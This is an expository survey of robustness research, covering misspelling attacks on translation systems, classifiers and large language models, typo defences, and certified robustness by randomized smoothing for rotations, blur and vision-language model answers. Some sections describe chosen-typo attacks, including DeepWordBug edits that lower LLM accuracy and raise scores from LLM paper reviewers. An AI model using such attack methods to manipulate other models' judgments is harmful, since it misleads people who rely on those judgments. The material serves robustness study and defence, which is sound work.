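*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three translation systems. Nematus used byte-pair tokens, char2char read and wrote single characters, and charCNN computed a vector for each word from its letters. The errors were random. One test swapped two inner letters in every word of at least four letters, and another replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key. A third test used misspellings that people had made, which were available for up to half of the words. The table shows BLEU scores for German-to-English translation, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

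| System | Unaltered | Swapped letters | Neighbouring keys | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

One error per word is a heavy dose, but a German speaker easily translated a scrambled sentence that defeated the systems.

Belinkov and Bisk then built a system that represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. An average ignores order, so scrambling a word's letters cannot affect this system. However, the system also cannot distinguish anagrams, so it scored lower on unaltered French, 34.3 compared with 42.5 for charCNN. Neighbouring-key errors still reduced its score to 4.3.

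Training on misspelt text worked better, but mainly for the kinds of error in the training data. A German charCNN trained on keyboard errors scored 33.3 on such errors and only 10.1 on swaps. One trained on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard errors and human errors scored about 30 or more on all of them. Systems trained only on artificial errors did poorly on human ones. In a small German sample, about two thirds of the human errors were phonetic misspellings or missing letters, which the artificial errors did not imitate. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported better results from training on a broader mixture of artificial errors, which recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to human errors. But the mixture made no significant difference on a separate collection of noisy text.

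### One chosen edit

An attacker who can choose the edits needs far fewer of them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacks could add, drop, replace or swap the inner letters of longer words. They tried every possible single edit until the label changed, and used a greedy search for two edits.

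| What the classifier reads | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The word-level classifier lost the least accuracy, although it could not use misspelt words. It treated nearly all of them as the same unknown word, so an attacker could erase a word but do little else to it. A classifier that reads characters or word pieces receives a different input for each misspelling, and the attacker can try them all.

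As a defence, Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. A recurrent network then reads the whole sentence in this form and predicts the intended words. Swapping inner letters does not change the recogniser's input, so BERT's accuracy with the best version stayed at 88.3% under any number of swaps. When the attacker could make one edit of any kind, that version raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%. Adversarial training reached only 47.0%, because it did not carry over to words that the attacker had not misspelt during training.

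The most accurate recogniser was not the best defence. When the main recogniser failed to identify a word, one version consulted a second model with a larger vocabulary, and another simply substituted the neutral word "a". The first got 6.9% of words wrong and the second 10.6%, but BERT's accuracy after one edit was 73.0% with the first and 75.0% with the second. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they define as

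$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs}}{\text{number of altered texts}}\right].$$

It measures how many different inputs an attacker can force on the classifier. It was 14.7% with the second model and 11.3% with the neutral word.

### Giving many spellings one code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, turned low sensitivity into a guarantee. A fixed function $\alpha$ replaces each word with a code, and the classifier $g$ sees only the codes:

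$$f(x) = g(\alpha(x)).$$

If an altered text $x'$ has the same codes as $x$, then $f(x') = f(x)$ for any $g$. The unknown-word marker, the average of letter vectors and the unordered letter count all work by mapping many strings to the same representation.

Two words must share a code if they share a typo. For example, "aut" can come from deleting a letter from "aunt" or adding one to "at". The simplest method links all pairs of words that share a typo and gives every connected group one code. This also gives "at" and "about" the same code, because they are connected through other words even though they share no typo.

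A second method balances two quantities:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\|v_w - \mu_w\|_2^2.$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of the word $w$ and $|B(w)|$ is the number of codes its typos can produce. The vector $v_w$ has a 1 for $w$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_w$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over all words with the same code. The method starts with a separate code for each word and repeatedly makes the merge that most improves a weighted sum of the two objectives.

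Under the second formula, giving two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ the same code lowers Fid by $2pq/(p+q)$. The drop is 0.01 if each word makes up 1% of a text, but about 0.0002, or 50 times less, if one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones, and the classifier does badly mainly on sentences where the rare word matters.

Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. A film review then has about $10^{97}$ altered versions on average. For 66% of reviews, all of these versions have the same codes, so a single run of the classifier covers them all. For nearly all the others, a computer can list the possible codes and test each one, so the resulting worst-case accuracy is exact.

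BERT with the balanced codes had an average worst-case accuracy of 71.3% over six classification tasks. Against a simple search, BERT alone reached 6.6% and BERT with the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues reached 35.3%. These two figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. But the codes reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The guarantee covers only the allowed typos, so Charmer could defeat this defence with capital letters and punctuation marks.

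### Reading characters or bytes

A model that reads characters avoids broken tokens. "Prpblem" differs from "problem" in one of seven inputs, and the other six keep their positions. The same is true of a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, as long as each letter takes one byte. But replacing a Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike puts two bytes in place of one, which shifts all the bytes after it.

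The early experiments suggest that reading characters helps against random errors but not against errors chosen to mislead the model. With random neighbouring-key errors, char2char kept 10% of its German BLEU score and the token-based Nematus kept 2%. With human errors, they kept 42% and 31%. But after one chosen edit, the film-review classifier that read only characters kept 46% of its accuracy, while BERT kept 51% and the classifier that read whole words kept 74%.

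Both comparisons are rough because the systems also differed in design and training, and neither included a byte-level model of modern size. Many current tokenizers can represent any string without a marker for unknown words. They split misspelt words into smaller tokens, and each misspelling gets its own sequence, so an attacker has many misspellings to try.

### Random typos in recent language models

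In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words, making one random error in each. They used four benchmarks: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), choosing the continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
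|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering increased the damage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that early misreadings spread through the longer chain of reasoning. The tests of the two GPT models used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the 5.7-point gap between the two settings for neighbouring-key errors is about two standard errors, assuming the answers are independent.

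Some of these losses are not adversarial errors, because the typos also hit numbers and can change the correct answer. Swapping the digits of "12 eggs", for example, gives "21 eggs", which makes it a different problem. Among mathematics problems that four open models had solved, swaps led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they hit a number and 33% otherwise. Changed numbers probably explain less of the loss on the other benchmarks.

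Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to broken tokens. Filler words such as "um" lengthened the text about as much as typos did but hardly affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced about three token vectors per misspelt mathematics problem with vectors from the clean version, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. But the number of broken tokens poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned documents broke up more words than swaps did, yet its accuracy in mathematics was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps.

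The size of the effect is also uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, swaps at the same 10% rate lowered the score by 28 points in one of their experiments and by 1 point in another.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in French. The researchers left numbers unchanged and had two language models check that each question kept its answer, with human reviewers checking a sample. The seven tasks included rating reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered the scores of six models by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Leaving numbers unchanged probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Zhu and colleagues, though the languages, models and tasks also differ.

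### What has improved with size

Within each of the two model families that Yu and colleagues tested, larger models lost less accuracy. The table shows averages across keyboard errors, missing accents and missing apostrophes. The last column shows the increase in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Points lost | Increase in negative log-likelihood |
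|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 1.8 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 1.3 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 0.7 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 0.6 | 0.024 |

The probabilities did not become more stable as the models got larger, and in the Gemma family they became less stable. This matters because an attacker can use small changes in probability to find the next edit. When an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had usually barely preferred the correct option.

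Other results on size are mixed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's scores on BoolQ and GSM8K by only about one point, but swaps lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was not clearly better than GPT-4o. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small models and found no clear link between size and robustness. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports noticeable losses in both small and large models, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not help.

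Correcting the text first does not reliably help either. In French, a standard spelling checker recovered between 0.2 and 0.9 points at the higher error rate. In the English tests, a spelling checker helped with neighbouring-key errors but made swaps worse, often changing them to the wrong word. When Llama-3.1-8B had to repair the text itself, its accuracy on misspelt BoolQ questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages that contained the answers.

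### Chosen edits in question answering, code and review

Good results with random typos are weak evidence of how a model performs in the worst case. If 1% of the 2,600 single substitutions in a text of 100 characters change the model's answer, a random one will rarely matter, but an attacker can choose any of the 26 that do.

Dubrovsky and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and let it alter the question and instructions but not the answer options. Accuracy fell from 74% to 59% for Qwen2-7B, from 59% to 47% for Mistral-7B and from 69% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Questions altered for one model lowered the accuracy of the other two by at most 5 points, so most of the damage came from choosing edits to suit a particular model. The size of the drop for Qwen2-7B is doubtful, however, because a second experiment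 with the same attack and model shows no drop.

In coding tasks, a typo in a variable name can break the program a model has to complete, even if the model understands the task. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) therefore confines its typos to the written description of the task. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, such as CodeLlama and Llama 3, on altered code, descriptions and comments. Character edits had mixed effects, and changes to whole words did more harm. Llama 3, a general model, was more robust in some tests than CodeLlama, which specialises in code.

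In automated peer review, the attacker is an author who wants a better score. Lin and colleagues first had a model review each paper, looked for passages that the review repeated, and let DeepWordBug misspell words there. The model gave eight scores from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded if their sum rose by at least one point. On 523 conference papers, the results were:

| Model | Success | Average increase in total score | Queries per paper |
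|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 3.4 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4.4 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 2.6 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.6 | 55 |

The edits changed about 1% of the characters in the affected sentences. The models' settings allowed randomness, so the same paper could get different scores on different runs. The attack kept the highest total it found. If the total for an unaltered paper varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 50 runs would exceed a typical run by about 3.4 points, even without typos. Scoring each unaltered paper 50 times would show how much of the increase the misspellings caused.

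## Certificates for rotations, brightness changes and other continuous transformations

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, yields certificates against additive noise. One step in the argument determines whether it can also yield them against changes in brightness, blur or rotation.

### The step that needs composition

Suppose that an attacker adds $\delta$ to an image $x$ and the defender then adds random noise $\eta$. Since

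$$(x+\delta)+\eta = x+(\delta+\eta),$$

the vote on the attacked image is the same as a vote on the original with noise centred on $\delta$ instead of zero. Moving the centre of Gaussian noise by a distance $r$ can lower a label's probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ at worst, or raise it to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$ at most. The leading label therefore stays ahead if

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{r}{\sigma},$$

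and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Only the regrouping requires the attack to be an addition. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with a condition on a family of transformations $\psi$:

$$\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x)) = \psi_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

The defender adds noise to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels, and the same formula gives a radius in units of that parameter. If image rotations composed perfectly, noise with a standard deviation of 30° would certify every rotation of up to 38° when $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$.

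Li and colleagues loosened the condition further in TSS. They call a transformation $\phi$ resolvable if an attack with parameter $\alpha$ followed by noise $\beta$ equals a single transformation with a combined parameter:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

This is the rule for semigroup actions, but it also requires $\gamma_\alpha$ to be smooth and one-to-one, with a derivative that is never zero. One can then calculate how the attack changes the distribution of the noise. The worst classifier with a given $p_A$ gives the leading label exactly where the noise's likelihood under attack is lowest relative to its original likelihood. The certificate holds if the label still wins for this classifier.

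Changes of brightness and contrast are resolvable but do not simply add up. Li and colleagues write them as $e^k(x+b)$, with one brightness shift $b$ and one factor $e^k$ for the whole picture. Applying $(k,b)$ and then $(k',b')$ gives

$$e^{k+k'}\big(x + b + e^{-k}b'\big).$$

The attacker's contrast change thus rescales the defender's brightness noise by $e^{-k}$, and the certificate has to allow for this. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate for the whole stated range of changes. For changes of up to 40% in both brightness and contrast, it was 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on ImageNet. Attacks cut the accuracy of ordinary networks to 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

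Li and colleagues also treat whole-pixel shifts as additive when a mirror image of the picture's edge fills the gap, which isn't strictly correct. Moving the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right pushes out the 4, and moving the row back cannot restore it. Shifts would be exactly additive if pixels that left on one side reappeared on the other. A defender can also avoid the problem by testing every shift, since there are only finitely many.

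### Gamma correction and 8-bit pictures

Gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment, raises every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power $\gamma$. Powers below 1 brighten the picture and powers above 1 darken it. The results stay between 0 and 1, so software never has to cap them, though it may have to after a brightness shift.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, start from the rule

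$$(x^\gamma)^\beta = x^{\gamma\beta}.$$

Applying two of these transformations in a row multiplies their exponents, and an exponent of 1 leaves the input unchanged. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a defender can add Gaussian noise to $\log\gamma$. A certified radius of $R$ for $\log\gamma$ then covers all exponents from $e^{-R}$ to $e^R$.

They also drew the exponent directly from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values. If its median is 1, the random exponent exceeds $z$ with probability $2^{-z^2}$. Against an attacker who lowers the exponent, the worst classifier is right only when the combined exponent exceeds a threshold $t$, where $2^{-t^2} = p_A$. An attack with exponent $\gamma$ reduces the probability of the right label to $2^{-(t/\gamma)^2} = p_A^{1/\gamma^2}$. This stays above one half if $\gamma$ exceeds $\gamma_1$, and a similar argument gives an upper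 limit $\gamma_2$:

$$\gamma_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\log p_A}{\log \frac12}}, \qquad \gamma_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1-p_A)}{\log\frac12}}.$$

For $p_A = 0.9$, the certificate covers exponents from 0.39 to 1.82. It extends further towards brightening, by a factor of about 2.6 (1/0.39), compared with 1.82 towards darkening. On CIFAR-10, Rayleigh noise gave better certificates than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise for small exponents, but not for all.

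With exact arithmetic, certified accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-10 for exponents between 0.154 and 2.44, and 63% on ImageNet for exponents between 0.1 and 2.68. But images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and rounding to these levels breaks the composition rule. For example, squaring the pixel values turns levels 0 to 11 into level 0, so taking the square root afterwards cannot recover the original levels.

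To allow for rounding, Muravev and Petiushko first used a vote over Gaussian noise to make the classifier robust to small additive changes, then took a second vote over exponents. Depending on the settings, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 13–20% for exponents from 0.71 to 1.33, and to 18–33% for exponents from 0.86 to 1.15.

Much of this drop comes from the amount of computation that voting twice requires. With 50 noisy copies for each of 40 exponents, one picture takes 2,000 runs of the network, which kept the number of exponents small. At the stricter of the two confidence levels, a picture could qualify for the wider range only if all 40 exponents led to the same label.

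### Blur

The strengths of successive Gaussian blurs add up, but a blur's strength cannot be negative, and Gaussian noise centred on zero would be negative half of the time. Li and colleagues therefore use one-sided noise, such as an exponential distribution with mean $m$.

The certificate for exponential noise follows from a short calculation. An attack of strength $\alpha$ rules out total strengths below $\alpha$ and multiplies the probability density of all others by $e^{\alpha/m}$. In the worst case, every draw below $\alpha$ had favoured the leading label. Its probability after the attack is then $1-e^{\alpha/m}(1-p_A)$, while the runner-up has at most $e^{\alpha/m}p_B$. The leading label wins if

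$$\alpha < -m\log(1-p_A+p_B).$$

For $m = 10$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the limit is 39. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give a limit of 23 for an additive parameter that can take either sign. The comparison assumes the classifier is equally confident under both kinds of noise.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.6% for blur strengths of up to 16, measured as the squared width of the blurring kernel in pixels. An ordinary network classified 3.4% of images correctly under attack. On ImageNet, with strengths of up to 36, certified accuracy was 51.6%, and an ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 8.2%.

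These certificates are computed for the sharp original. If an attacker has already blurred the picture a defender receives, a certificate for that picture covers only further blurring, so it does not show that the sharp original would have received the same label.

### Turning a picture twice

Rotation fails the composition rule because each rotation interpolates pixels and blurs the image, so rotating twice doesn't give the same result as rotating once by the total angle. When the input has already been rotated, the copies used in the vote have been rotated twice rather than once, and the smoothing argument no longer relates that vote to the vote on the original image.

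A defender can ignore the difference and vote anyway. When Fischer and colleagues took a vote over predictions at 1,000 random angles, CIFAR-10 accuracy under a worst-of-100 rotation attack rose from 26% to 85%. But they chose the damaging angles by attacking the classifier without the vote, so an attacker who targets the vote might do more harm. Engstrom and colleagues found that voting alone hardly helped against an attacker who could also shift the picture.

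For a proof, Fischer and colleagues bound the interpolation error. If $T_\beta$ is a rotation by $\beta$ with interpolation, they look for a number $E$ such that

$$\|T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\|_2 \leq E.$$

The defence then uses two votes. For each random angle, an inner vote over copies with Gaussian pixel noise gives a label that no additive change of length up to $E$ can alter. A copy rotated twice therefore gets the same label as one rotated once, so an outer vote over the angles can use the certificate for composable transformations. On MNIST, this took 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each, or 2 million runs of the network per picture.

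The error is large compared with the radii that smoothing can certify. It was about 0.45 for MNIST and 0.55 for CIFAR-10, even after Fischer and colleagues blurred the pictures and masked their edges. On ImageNet, a bound of 0.95 covered 75% of pictures and gave a certified accuracy of 12% for rotations of up to 30°. Raising the bound to 1.35 covered 99% of pictures but reduced certified accuracy to 6%. The ImageNet bounds were estimated from ten random angles per test rather than proved, so those certificates hold only against random attacks.

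A deployed classifier faces a further problem because the incoming picture may already be rotated and the original is unknown. This doesn't matter for additive noise, because if $x'$ is within the certified radius of $x$, then $x$ is also within that radius of $x'$. With interpolated rotation, though, rotating $x'$ back does not give $x$. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish a distributional guarantee, which describes how often a classifier is robust on typical originals, from an individual guarantee for the incoming picture.

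One of their methods obtains an individual guarantee by computing an interval for each pixel of the unknown original. In their example, if the angle is between 23° and 26°, one original pixel value must lie between 0.73 and 1. The method then bounds the interpolation error for every original consistent with these intervals. Another method needs less computation and uses an error bound measured on training pictures, which holds for only about 99% of pictures. It certified 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, and their labels were correct and matched those of the originals.

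### Covering the range of angles

Li and colleagues avoid composing rotations by using only additive pixel noise in their vote. Each rotated copy of a picture then has an ordinary certificate, valid in a ball around that copy. If the balls around enough copies cover the whole curve of rotated pictures, no angle in the range can change the label.

For angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$, the largest gap is

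$$M = \max_{\alpha}\,\min_i\,\|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2,$$

and the certificate holds if all the copies have the correct label and $M$ is smaller than the smallest certified radius.

Moving the single white pixel that lies 10 pixels from the centre by a fraction $a$ of a pixel along a row or column changes the picture by about $\sqrt2\,a$. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore covers about 0.35 pixels of movement, or 2° of rotation, in each direction. Balls around about 15 rotated copies would cover the range from −30° to 30°. An ordinary photograph needs many more copies because nearly every pixel changes as it turns. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 angles.

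To extend the proof to the gaps between sampled angles, the method measures distances at a finer set of angles, 200 per gap in the same example, and adds a margin based on how fast the pixel values can change. It doesn't need votes at these finer angles. Calculating the distances and margin took under two seconds per picture. This calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so a defender can reuse the result for other models.

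The system also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so how software fills the corners no longer matters. This discards about 21% of a square picture.

### Learning the transformation

Some changes, such as the streaks of a zooming camera, have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation in the form

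$$\tau(\theta,x) = H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_1$ encodes the parameter, $F_2$ encodes the picture, and $H$ turns their sum into the transformed picture. The defender adds noise to $\theta$ and to the sum inside the network. The second noise has as many values as the picture. In this enlarged space, the network's imitation of the transformation becomes resolvable, even if the original transformation isn't.

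If $F_1$ is linear with matrix $A_1$, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{1}{2M^*}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big), \qquad M^* = \max_\xi\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\Big\|\frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi}-A_1\Big\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the attack parameter, $y_\xi$ is the transformed picture, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the sizes of the two kinds of noise. The last term measures how far the transformation is from composing by addition. If it is zero, the formula gives the usual radius. More inner noise reduces this term but also makes the picture harder to recognise.

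The imitation always has some error. Hao and colleagues prove that if this error is below $\varepsilon$, the radius for the true transformation is at least $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ is a constant that depends on the imitation. The error must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every attack parameter, so measuring it at a few settings is not enough. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. Earlier methods gave no certificates for these changes.

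### Certified accuracy at the same angles

The table compares certified accuracy for rotations. It includes DeepG, a method without random noise that Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019.

| Method | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Hao and colleagues | 95.7% | 65.6% | – | – |
| Fischer and colleagues | 82% | 37% | 22% | 16%, random attacks only |
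| DeepG | at most 85.8%, for ±30° | 62.5% | 10.6% | – |

The methods used differently trained networks, so part of each difference may come from the training. Still, the gap between Li and colleagues' result and the others at ±30° on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss. Hao and colleagues attribute their lower score for rotation to the more precise bound that Li and colleagues derived.

On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier built by Li and colleagues classified 69.4% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried with rotations of up to ±30°, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the two were almost equal, at 37.8% and 37.0%. For zooms of up to 30%, the ordinary ImageNet network did better under attack, at 49.8% against 36.4%. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on these zooms is proven to be at least 26.4%, whereas the ordinary network has no such guarantee and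 could do worse under a stronger attack.

### Verification without noise

DeepG certifies the network itself rather than a vote over noisy copies. It needs no composition rule because it only has to enclose the set of pictures the attacker can produce. As the angle varies, each pixel's value traces a curve, which DeepG encloses between two straight lines. A separate program then carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the picture has a certificate that holds with certainty.

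Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, break the construction of the lower line into three steps:

1. Sample some angles and fit the highest line, on average, that stays below the pixel's value at all of them.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle.
3. Lower the line far enough to stay below the curve between the sampled angles too.

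Suppose the gap is 0.01 in the middle of a 2° interval and can change by at most 0.05 per degree. At the ends, 1° away, it could fall to 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the line has to drop by 0.04. Dividing the interval into ten pieces reduces the allowance within each piece from 0.05 to 0.005 and usually gives a much tighter line.

DeepG solved a separate optimization problem for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the best line in the first step touches at least one sampled point. Their tool, Super-DeepG, therefore tries each point with a direct formula and handles all pixels at once on a graphics processor. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30°, both tools certified 98%, but Super-DeepG cut the time per picture from 211 seconds to 0.4. For CIFAR-10 pictures rotated within ±10°, both certified 65%, and the time fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor,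 so different hardware explains part of the speed-up. Each test used only 100 pictures.

Another successor, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), encloses each curve more tightly but needs a slow solver. With MNIST rotations divided into 6° intervals, it certified 91% of digits and Super-DeepG 86%. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98%, still in less time than the 2024 method. FGV, also a successor, uses simpler and faster bounds but mainly suits networks trained for it. On a CIFAR-10 network without such training, FGV's certified accuracy stopped rising at 23%, however finely the researchers divided the angles, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

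Size remains the main obstacle. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5°. Smoothing certifies more pictures over wider ranges on full-sized ImageNet, but it has a small chance of error and needs many runs per prediction. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work on recognising runways for landing aircraft, reject smoothing because they need a guarantee without that chance of error.

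### When the correct output should turn too

All these certificates guarantee that a label stays the same, but in some tasks the correct output changes with the input. For example, if a drone's camera turns, the path a model predicts for a person in the picture should turn with it.

Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness for such tasks by undoing the transformation before comparing outputs. For an original $x$, a slightly altered input $x'$ and a transformation $g$, they require

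$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\big) \leq \delta$$

for every $g$ in the group and every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

Suppose a model predicts the direction (1, 0) for a picture, and an attacker rotates the picture anticlockwise by 90° and adds faint noise. If the model now predicts (0.05, 0.99), rotating this back by 90° gives (0.99, −0.05), which is 0.05 from the original prediction. An unchanged prediction of (1, 0) would become (0, −1) after the same correction, which is 1.41 from the original.

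If the model is exactly equivariant, then $g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x') = f(x')$, so an ordinary certificate against small changes is enough, as it is for invariant classifiers. To get one by smoothing, the defender has to choose noise that preserves the symmetry. For example, Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions works for rotations of a point cloud, because rotating the noise does not change its distribution. Noise that is stronger along one axis would break the symmetry.

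### Votes over a vision-language model's answers

A vision-language model rarely answers two noisy copies of a picture in the same words, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless" or groups answers with the same meaning. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the picture, leaves the question unchanged and takes a vote over the classes. The certificate covers additive noise in the picture, but not rotations or changes to the text.

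The judge can make mistakes. With two classes and an error rate of $\epsilon$ in both directions, a measured share $q$ corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If the measured majority is 90% and the error rate is 5%, the true majority is 94%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that using $q$ directly is safe whenever the error rate is below one half. Their conclusion assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If a judge labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, a model that is harmless half the time appears harmless 60% of the time. The certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are actually harmless.

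Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, which is impractical for a large model. Seferis and colleagues argue that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer runs reduces the certified radius only slightly. The reduction is greatest when the votes are unanimous. With at most a 0.1% chance of error, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of $1.5\sigma$ and 10,000 certify $3.2\sigma$.

Some systems discard noisy copies of an input when the model is unsure about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can make the standard certified radius too large. In its example, the input is a single number, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the system keeps only noisy values below −1 (label 0) or above 1 (label 1). For the input −0.1, 18.4% of all noisy values fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so label 0 gets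 57.6% of the values that are kept. With this share, the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the system's label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away from the input.

The error arises because the proof concerns the probability of a fixed event, but the share of surviving votes changes as the input moves. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error without changing the classifier. Using 18.4% and 13.6% in the formula then gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the standard radius for a published system that filters votes by confidence.

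### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make models secure. A certificate applies to the input the system received and does not show whether someone has tampered with it, so an adversarial example can have its own certificate. In experiments, researchers know the true labels and count only correct predictions, which a deployed system cannot do.

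Attackers can also use verification. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that adversarial examples keep working under a range of geometric transformations. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use a published radius to learn where not to search, and recommend showing it only to trusted users.

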